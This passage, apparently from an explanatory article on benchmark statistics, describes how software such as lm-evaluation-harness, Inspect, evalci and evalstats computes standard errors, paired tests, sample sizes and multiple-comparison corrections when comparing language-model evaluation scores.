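The released file for methods A and B would have 3,000 rows, each with a question identifier, the method, the run number and the score. Including the text of the answers would let others check the grading. Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to release question-level results too, ideally with several answers per question, so that others can separate the two kinds of noise.

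### What current software calculates

Software can now do most of this arithmetic. lm-evaluation-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect both run benchmarks and print a standard error beside a model's score. This normally estimates how much one method's score would vary with a new set of questions. To compare two methods, users need the saved results for each question.

The evalci library by Chandrahas reads results from lm-evaluation-harness. It calculates the difference between two models' scores, a bootstrap interval, and a p-value from a permutation test, a bootstrap test or McNemar's test, then writes a sentence reporting the result. With three runs, users should choose the permutation test and apply it to each question's average score across the runs.

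The library's quick formula for the required number of questions treats the two models' scores as independent. For methods like A and B, it gives about 3,500 questions to detect a 3-point gain, while a paired comparison with one run of each method needs only about 870. The library also has a simulation option that accounts for some questions being hard for both models.

The evalstats package by Arawjo chooses the interval and test automatically from the type and amount of data. It accepts a column for the run number and reports how much each question's results vary between runs. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. Another package, bayes_evals, calculates the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks. Arawjo notes that Weave and promptfoo, two popular commercial evaluation tools, offered no measure of uncertainty when he wrote, and that his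 own earlier program drew bar charts without error bars.

Researchers still have to choose the target, the smallest difference that matters and the number of runs. They must also correct for any selection that happened before the analysis. The evalci library can apply a Holm correction to every pair of models in a results file, but if a researcher tried twenty settings and saved only the best one, the correction won't account for the other nineteen.
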